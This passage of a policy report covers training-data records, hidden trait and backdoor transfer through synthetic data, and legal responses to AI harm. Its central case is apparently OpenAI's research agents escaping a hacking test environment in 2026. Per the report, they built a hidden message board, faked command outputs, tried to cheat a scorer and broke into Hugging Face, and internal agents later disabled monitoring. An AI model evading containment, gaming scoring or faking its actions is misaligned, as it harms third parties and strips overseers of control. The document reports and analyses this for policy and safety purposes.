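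They then used a misaligned teacher, a model that had developed broadly harmful tendencies after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its students still answered some innocent questions in misaligned ways, such as by recommending murder. The rate of misaligned answers was about 10% after training on the number lists, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. It was about 8% after training on school mathematics solutions, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers that showed no sign of misalignment.

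Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references in the data by reading samples, asking an AI model to judge them, and showing the data to a model in its prompt. None of these methods reliably found any. An inspector with a complete and accurate copy of the training data would have seen correct sums and lists of numbers.

There is some doubt about how much this matters in practice. In the original experiments, traits passed only between models that had the same starting point or closely matched behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and often when they changed the model's standing instructions.

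Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training a whole model, and also between models with different starting points, data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker between different models. In the runs where a preference clearly passed between copies of one small model, the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student came from the same family but differed in their starting point or the order of their data, the median was between about 1 and 6 points.

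The effect therefore seems to be real, but it isn't yet clear how often it would cause trouble in a commercial model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that newly learned abilities and backdoors can pass in the same way as favourite animals. Careful screening may not stop it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that even screeners who knew about a planted trait couldn't reliably remove it from the data. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of the finished model.

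A record can only reveal this if it includes the text's source as well as the text itself. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher model determines the direction in which the student's behaviour shifts, and the data determines the size of the shift. A useful record would therefore name the exact version of the model that wrote each batch of data. California's law doesn't require that much detail, and OpenAI's summary for the EU doesn't provide it.

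Even the teacher model's exact name helps only if somebody knows that the teacher was misaligned. As with poisoning, the record may be most valuable later, when a company discovers a fault in one model and needs to know which others learned from it.

### Checking that a record is true

All this assumes that the developer keeps the record honestly. A developer could leave out anything it wanted to hide, and a regulator reading the record would have no obvious way to notice.

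The simplest check is a signed dataset record. Before training, the developer computes a short code called a hash from its data, signs it and deposits it with a regulator. Changing even one word in the data would produce a different hash, so the developer couldn't swap the files later without detection. The technology is old, reliable and widely used by software companies. But the record proves only that the files haven't changed, and the developer could still have trained the model on other data as well.

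An auditor could look for that by inspecting the training itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer hands over copies of the model saved at different points in training, and the auditor checks that training on the declared data turns each copy into the next. Checking every step would mean repeating the whole training run, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. Developers may also refuse to hand over their weights. There seems to have been no public trial of such an audit at a frontier company, and the outside assessors that OpenAI has let in do a different job.

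*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any method that lets a developer convince a checker what data produced a model. One of the paper's methods uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen. This can help confirm that the developer used the data it declared, but it is bad at catching data the developer added in secret, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026).

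Liu and Sharma built a system that takes a fingerprint of the data at each step of training, and of the model before and after, and adds these to a signed chain. It also reruns a random sample of steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. If a developer used undeclared data in 300 steps and the system reran 1% of all steps, the reruns would miss all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

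In tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap training text in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. However, the researchers trained that model on two chips, and a frontier developer uses many thousands. The practical version also works only if the developer cannot tamper with the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

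A more ambitious approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove that a developer fine-tuned a model only on approved data, without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such proofs can cover every training step, or only a particular property of the training, which takes less computation.

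This solves only part of the trade-secret problem that xAI raised in its lawsuit. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data but not the training process, which is often a secret too. The proofs are also slow. Liu and Sharma cite one method that needs up to a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, 1/200 the size of the largest model they tested.

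Verification would be most useful for claims about filtering. A regulator could confirm that specific documents about dangerous viruses were absent from the training data, although a check for exact matches would miss a paraphrase. But a dataset that contained 250 poisoned documents, or lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model, would still pass every check if the developer declared it honestly.

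### What each kind of record could expose

In the table, a confidential record is assumed to include the data itself, the filters, and the name of any model that wrote part of the data. A verified record adds proof that the developer used this data and no other.

| Source of danger | Public summary | Confidential full record | Verified record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | At best, that the developer tried to filter it out | What the filter removed and what it missed | Whether the developer really trained on the filtered data |
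| Poisoned documents | That outsiders could have edited some sources | The documents, once someone knows what to look for | Data that the developer or an employee added in secret |
| Traits from another model | That some data is synthetic, and perhaps which models wrote it | Which model version wrote which data | Whether the developer left any model's output off the record |
| Rewards during training | Almost nothing | Little, unless it also covers tasks and scoring | Little, unless the proof also covers tasks and scoring |
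| Use after release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Public summaries of training data do very little for safety. A confidential record is much better, mainly for judging whether a model truly lacks certain knowledge and for tracing a fault after someone has found it. Verifying the record adds useful protection against a dishonest developer, but no method has yet been publicly shown to work on anything close to a frontier model.

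The gap in the rewards row is serious because companies now train their models with reinforcement learning. If the software that scores a model's attempts accidentally rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat on tasks that look innocent. A list of the books and websites a developer collected wouldn't include those tasks or the scoring software. Cloud and colleagues warn that the habit could then pass to later models trained on the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning appears harmless.

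Other dangers arise after training. A customer can give a model a search tool, a company's passwords or permission to run code, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't have shown whether the test environment that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 was secure enough to contain them.

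## The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment built to measure how well they could hack. Without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and members of Congress proposed two new liability laws. Most rules are hard to apply to the incident because the measurable harm was small and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never meant to release.

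### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models for internal use. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In many of these tasks, each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system, and then a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The people who handled the outage repaired the system without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and testing resumed.

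The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. By 8 July they had rebuilt their message board and got back online. From 10 July they used credentials left exposed on the web and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the week they studied and 700 joined the attack.

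Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to fake correct answers. But they had read about ExploitGym online and expected its automatic scorer to reject answers they got by cheating. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around. The agents' stated motive differs from the first explanation OpenAI (2026) gave in July, that the models were after the test's solutions.

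The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the break-in spread, the questions a court would probably care about most.

### Who was harmed, and how the public found out

Hugging Face reported on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It later said the AI agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

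By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on other online services and took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents launched the main attack from a customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform, without breaking into Modal itself. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face seems to have published a figure for the incident's cost.

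OpenAI learned late that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, ten days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers.

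### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its corporate arm, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts behind them, so the two sides mostly disagree about what OpenAI knew and whether it was honest.

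| Issue | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A team saw forbidden internet use in late May, and some early signals should have led to a faster response | OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs |
| Safeguards | The test ran without the protections that customers' models have, and without monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight |
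| Foreseeability | OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through unknown flaws | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Openness | OpenAI has published detailed reports and let in outside investigators | OpenAI misled the public and withheld information from the state |

California also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents".

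It's hard to tell how bad this is without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that opens a forbidden web page might count as a loss of control, and 50 undisclosed cases like that would not be very alarming. But California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases containing health information.

The state got this number through an investigation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued. It alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this complaint. OpenAI hasn't yet had to answer the allegation in court. Still, the state seems to have learned more about OpenAI's incidents from a subpoena in a few weeks than the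 public had learned from the company's own disclosures.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The complaint's title page cites two statutes, neither of them SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI promised the public robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that these promises were misleading. The state must show that the promises were likely to deceive people, but not that any customer lost money because of them.

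A lot will depend on the exact words OpenAI used. The company says that before the incident it was monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its major training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. A promise to monitor "many" runs would therefore have been true, but it would have been false to promise constant oversight, as California says OpenAI did.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted well over 200,000 misleading communications. If a court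 found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

The second claim is public nuisance, which California's legislature put into statute in 1872. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community or a large number of people share, such as the use of a road or clean air. The state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to "abate" the nuisance, meaning remove or reduce the danger. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

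Lawyers have tried to apply nuisance law well beyond its traditional uses, with mixed results. California cities and counties used it against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of lawful products.

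California's case against OpenAI avoids that objection because it concerns how the company ran dangerous tests rather than a product it sold. This makes it closer to an ordinary nuisance case, in which a factory lets fumes drift over its neighbours. But the agents broke into particular companies' computers, so OpenAI can argue that this is a private wrong to those companies. California answers that any system connected to the internet could be broken into next.

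OpenAI can also argue that it has already dealt with the danger. It says it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and better isolates risky tests from the internet. California points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

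The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and fix the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations. The orders probably matter more than the money, because OpenAI's profit from testing a model it never sold would be difficult to calculate. A judge could require better isolation or outside checks, and could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. But the orders would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would be supervising AI research without help from a specialist agency.

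### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with the Attorney General. The parts of his statement that Boone quotes don't address the figures of 80 and 27.

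Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. The news site The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them and let independent researchers investigate the worst. But a practice can be careless even if a whole industry follows it. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

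He could have made a better argument, which is that combining voluntary disclosure with liability can discourage openness. California relied partly on OpenAI's own reports when it wrote its complaint. If publishing a frank account of an accident helps a state to sue, the next company may publish less. The obvious solution is to make reporting mandatory, so that a company can't protect itself by staying quiet. Courts could also reduce penalties for companies that come forward.

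Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to people who talked to ChatGPT. Florida's suit also includes a public-nuisance claim (PPC Land, 2026). California's case is different because Hugging Face had never used the model that harmed it.

### Two proposals in Congress

On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. His calls for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators argued companies would do more to prevent hacks if they faced civil and criminal liability.

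Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Chinese-language account by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different standard of fault for each of two groups:

- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
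- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

Current law is poorly suited to an accident like this one. Hacking is mainly a crime of intent, and no human at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what an agent does. Victims can already sue under the Act, typically if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. But Congress expressly ruled out suits over negligent software design, which is roughly what Hugging Face would want to allege.

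OpenAI was both the operator and the developer of the agents in July. It would have a good defence as operator, since it says it didn't know what its agents were doing. But as developer it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, because it was testing that ability. The case would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is close to ordinary negligence, and the main defence would be evidence that it had taken enough care.

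Negligence is an unusual basis for a prison sentence, though the Clean Water Act, for example, makes some negligent pollution a crime. A more practical objection concerns open-weight models, whose developers know that users can remove the safeguards. It isn't obvious what "reasonable" would mean for those developers. A strict standard could amount to a ban on releasing such models once they are good at hacking, and Congress should decide openly whether to impose one rather than leave that to a jury.

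A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim as helping people harmed by AI systems to sue for damages. Neither description specifies the standard of fault or the defences, so readers can't judge from them how far the bill would go. Hugging Face would need OpenAI's internal records if it still had to prove carelessness, but OpenAI's public reports would probably be enough if it had to prove only that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

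Hawley and Murphy's proposal covers only hacking, but it would give prosecutors a role, which matters when no victim wants to sue. Trahan's draft focuses on victims and could apply to many other kinds of harm. Neither proposal appears to have passed either chamber by early December, and bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way of enforcing AI safety, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Eastland expects companies to fight over who pays.

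### What SB 53 covered

State officials said SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Deception by a model was the only one of the law's reporting categories that might have applied.

The investigators' findings make this harder to settle. More than 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent pretended to run one command while running another. But those fakes were simple tests that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool the test's scoring software. OpenAI could argue that this software is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument is technically defensible, but it would be an odd reason not to tell the state that 700 agents had attacked a company.

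The wider reporting rule that Arnold and Llerena propose might have helped before the break-in. It would cover loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, so a 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, nearly a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. California couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but someone at the company would have had to write down what had happened and decide how serious it was. OpenAI's leaders might then have known about the message board before the July outage.

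### What damages could do

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence under existing state law and claim the cost of investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and repairing its systems. It might not recover much, since California courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover lost income, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property.

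Hugging Face is in a better position than those businesses, since the agents were inside its own servers. But the same court held in 2003, in a case about unwanted emails to Intel's employees, that someone who uses another's computer system without permission isn't liable for trespass unless they damage it or impair how it works. Hugging Face could probably meet that test. The owners of the five customer datasets would have more trouble, because the harm from a stranger seeing their data is hard to value in money.

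Small damages for a small loss aren't necessarily a problem. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 escapes like this cost their victims $2 million each, while the other one shuts down hospitals and costs $20 billion. The average cost is about $22 million per escape. A company that always paid in full would have the right incentive, even though it usually paid only $2 million. But if it could pay at most $5 billion, it would expect to pay only about $7 million per escape, less than a third of the harm. After a few $2 million escapes, its managers might also start to think of that as the normal cost.

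Victims may not want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for security teams that want to use its most capable hacking models. Hugging Face may well gain more from that relationship than from years in court. A state doesn't have this conflict of interest, and it can ask for changes and penalties without proving what anyone lost. That is a good reason to let public officials, as well as victims, enforce the rules, at least for near misses.

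### What a safety case would have had to show

A safety case for this test would have started from a claim such as "agents taking ExploitGym cannot reach any computer outside the test". OpenAI couldn't have argued that the models lacked the ability to escape, because it was trying to find out how good they were at hacking. It would have needed to show that its controls would hold against agents that were trying to get out. In particular, it would have had to answer these questions:

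1. What if the shared software has an unknown flaw? It had access to the internet, so one flaw could give the agents a way out.
2. What if the agents work together? A risk that looks small for one agent can be large for a crowd.
3. Who would notice an escape, and how quickly could they stop it?
4. Has anything happened in earlier tests that contradicts the claim?

The second question is easy to get wrong. Suppose OpenAI had shown that each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping. With 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that at least one escapes would be about 11% (1 − 0.9999^1200). Once one agent posts its method on a message board, the others can use it to escape too.

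OpenAI would have had no good answer to the third question. It says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had a reason to switch off some protections, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability and a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since an alert to the security team needn't lower a model's score. A competent reviewer would probably have asked about the lack of monitoring.

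The fourth question might have stopped the test. Agents had already reached the internet in May, so the claim was false by July. But someone would still have had to tell the person responsible for the safety case, and at OpenAI that kind of information didn't reach the people who needed it.

In hindsight, it's easy to design a safety case that would have caught the problem. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and a reviewer in June might have accepted that. The company might also have written at length about how strong its containment was without considering that the agents could cooperate. A safety case would still have improved the odds of catching the problem, mostly because the lack of monitoring was so obvious.

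### Accidents before release

A safety-case regime that applied only to releases would have done little here. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, and investigators estimated that the model it did release, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. SB 53's public model reports, the EU's model report and the White House's voluntary framework are all tied to a release, so none of them has to cover a model that stays inside the company. SB 53 does cover internal use through companies' safety frameworks and confidential risk summaries, but companies choose how to write both.

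Lawmakers could instead start the duty when a company first gives a capable model tools and a possible route to the internet. But companies run a great many tests, and the tests are how anyone finds out that a model is dangerous. If each test needed official approval, companies would be tempted to run fewer. A developer could write one safety case for a type of test environment and update it whenever the models became much more capable or an agent escaped. That would still be a lot of work, but OpenAI has had to do much of it since July, after delaying its training runs to rebuild its defences.

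## Strict liability for catastrophes: the model ARCH Act

The Hugging Face break-in did little measurable damage, so it is a poor guide to how courts would handle a real AI disaster. Victims suing for negligence would have to prove that the developer had been careless, mostly from the developer's own records. To spare them this, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a model bill on 24 July 2026 that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes however careful they had been. FLI argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) that the law already treats other ultrahazardous activities this way. No state appears to have enacted the bill by early December.

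The owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was good, and a company that uses dynamite has to pay if flying rock injures someone. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, compares frontier AI to both. Lawyers call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully.

Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that they also don't usually apply strict liability to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. Weil thinks frontier training is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, and expects the dispute to be about whether it remains highly risky even with reasonable care. The bill would settle this by classifying the development,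 training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous.

### What the bill would do

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, counts four kinds of harm as catastrophic:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

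Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over any twelve months, across all of a developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so a chatbot that harmed many people one at a time could meet FLI's definition but not California's. FLI's definition sets no minimum cost or number of victims for disruption of infrastructure, and a court would have to decide what "significant" means.

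A developer is liable only if it has used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, as in SB 53, and has a general model capable of causing harm on this scale. FLI leaves the number of operations in brackets for each state to settle. Liability doesn't depend on releasing the model, which is an advantage over rules that begin at release. If agents escaped from a test and took down a power grid, the developer would have to pay just as it would for a model it had sold.

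If several companies worked on the model that does the damage, the bill holds every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, including the developer of the original model and any that gave it substantial further training. They would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The chain also includes a developer whose model someone else copied by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. As written, the bill applies whether or not the developer agreed to the copying, though a very remote contribution wouldn't count.

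A developer that releases a model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. The liability covers any use of the model and any model derived from it.

Nearly everyone else is exempt, including businesses that use or resell the model, companies that build it into their own products, cloud providers, suppliers of datasets, universities and ordinary users. The exemption doesn't cover companies that share day-to-day management with the developer, so the developer couldn't avoid liability by setting up a subsidiary to run its model. Exempt parties can still face claims under other laws; for example, a hospital that used a model carelessly could be liable for negligence.

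Developers routinely use contracts to pass liability on to business customers, according to the bill's findings. For example, a contract might require a hospital to cover the developer's losses if someone sues. The bill would void such promises, called indemnities, for liability under the Act. Developers also could not use their terms of service to limit damages or force victims into private arbitration.

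The clause on indemnities seems too broad. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, which is what liability insurers do. FLI almost certainly did not intend to ban insurance, but a state adopting the bill should add an exception for it.

A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own or against its design. A regulator's acceptance of its safety case wouldn't protect it either, because liability doesn't depend on fault. Victims could sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The state's Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, and that cap wouldn't apply if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill leaves other claims and regulators' powers in place, so a state could have both the ARCH Act and a safety-case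 regime.

### Ninety-nine deaths, and a modified open model

Suppose a frontier model gives wrong advice about doses of a common medicine, and 99 people die within a year. The ARCH Act doesn't apply, so their families would have to prove negligence or a product defect. If one more person dies, the Act makes the developer liable for all 100 deaths, however careful it was. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when assessing rules, and courts tend to award somewhat less, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview. The developer could therefore be strictly liable for up to $1 billion.

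Each family would also have to show that the model had caused at least 99 other deaths. The bill allows class actions, which would help, but the developer's lawyers could defeat the whole claim by casting doubt on a single death.

The threshold keeps ordinary mistakes under ordinary law and saves the harshest rule for harms that victims and insurers can't absorb. But a lower payment for smaller disasters would avoid the sudden jump in liability. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have fallen outside the Act too.

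Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, would make AI developers liable for some harms even when fewer than a hundred people die. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that is asked to start a profitable internet business and sends out fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

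The rule for open models is easier to apply at first. Suppose a company called Larch releases the weights of a frontier model in 2027. A small start-up removes the safeguards and puts its version online, and in 2030 a criminal uses it to destroy $3 billion worth of industrial equipment. Larch would owe the full $3 billion if a court found this kind of misuse reasonably foreseeable. It would be hard to argue that it wasn't foreseeable, since people often remove safeguards from open models.

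The start-up would be exempt because it isn't a frontier developer. Even if it had agreed in Larch's licence to cover such losses, the bill would void that promise. Victims could still sue the criminal, or sue the start-up for negligence, but neither is likely to have $3 billion. If another frontier developer had made the changes, the victims could collect the full amount from either company.

An attack in 2033 would come after the five-year limit had expired. But the bill's general rule has no time limit, and it counts any frontier developer that released the weights as part of the chain. A court would probably apply the five-year limit anyway, since otherwise the limit would have no effect. FLI should have made this clear, because it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model it can never take back.

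### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a way to choose between liability and safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors:

1. **Knowledge.** If companies know more than a regulator about their risks and how to reduce them, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for the results.
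2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what a company owns, liability won't give it enough reason to be careful.
3. **The chance of avoiding a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may not find it worthwhile to sue.
4. **Administrative costs.** Courts have to deal only with the cases in which something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have caused any harm.

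The best argument for the ARCH Act is that a government using liability doesn't need to know which steps would make a model safe. Weil doubts that it does know. He told AXRP that some outsiders may understand the dangers better than the companies, but "I don't think Congress knows better". A safety-case regime shares some of this advantage, because the developer chooses the precautions and explains them. The reviewer only has to judge the explanation, which is still difficult but much easier than writing the rules.

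Strict liability would probably save little in administrative costs compared with safety-case reviews. Inspecting a handful of frontier developers is much less expensive than regulating every restaurant or factory, and one lawsuit over a catastrophe could cost more than years of reviews.

The other two factors count heavily against relying on liability alone. Companies are least able to pay for catastrophic harm, and an attacker may leave no evidence of which model they used.

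Shavell reached a similar conclusion about combining the two in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). In his model, regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know enough, and liability falls short because companies may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Either one can be better than the other, but using both is generally best.

### Harms too large to pay for

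*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when a company's assets are worth less than the harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its developer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. A precaution that halves the chance would save society $50 million a year and the developer only $5 million. If the precaution costs $20 million a year, a developer that considers only its own money will decline it.

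Strict liability doesn't solve this. The ARCH Act would make it easier to prove that the developer owed $100 billion, but the victims would still collect only $10 billion.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence may even work better here. He imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well take the larger profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, and then it would owe nothing.

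The same reasoning applies to the $20 million precaution. If a court would treat it as part of reasonable care, taking it would save the developer the whole $10 million a year that it expects to pay, instead of half. That is still less than the precaution costs. The developer would need at least $20 billion to lose for the precaution to be worthwhile under negligence, and at least $40 billion under strict liability.

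This assumes that courts can tell which precautions are reasonable. Economists also disagree about how general the result is. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, describe a case in which negligence can be better for society than strict liability, worse, or no different. The possibility of bankruptcy is therefore a good reason not to rely on liability alone, but a weaker reason to prefer negligence to the ARCH Act's strict liability.

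Ramakrishnan also worries that a company facing a ruinous judgment after causing a disaster might take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose. He thinks any kind of liability can have this effect, though strict liability makes it worse.

One response is to make companies hold enough assets or insurance before they start, an idea Shavell (2005) examined in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Weil suggests collecting some of the money before a disaster happens.

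### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

A near miss, in Weil's sense, is an accident that caused harm a company could pay for but that might easily have been far worse. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's losses. Weil told AXRP that courts should add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company risked.

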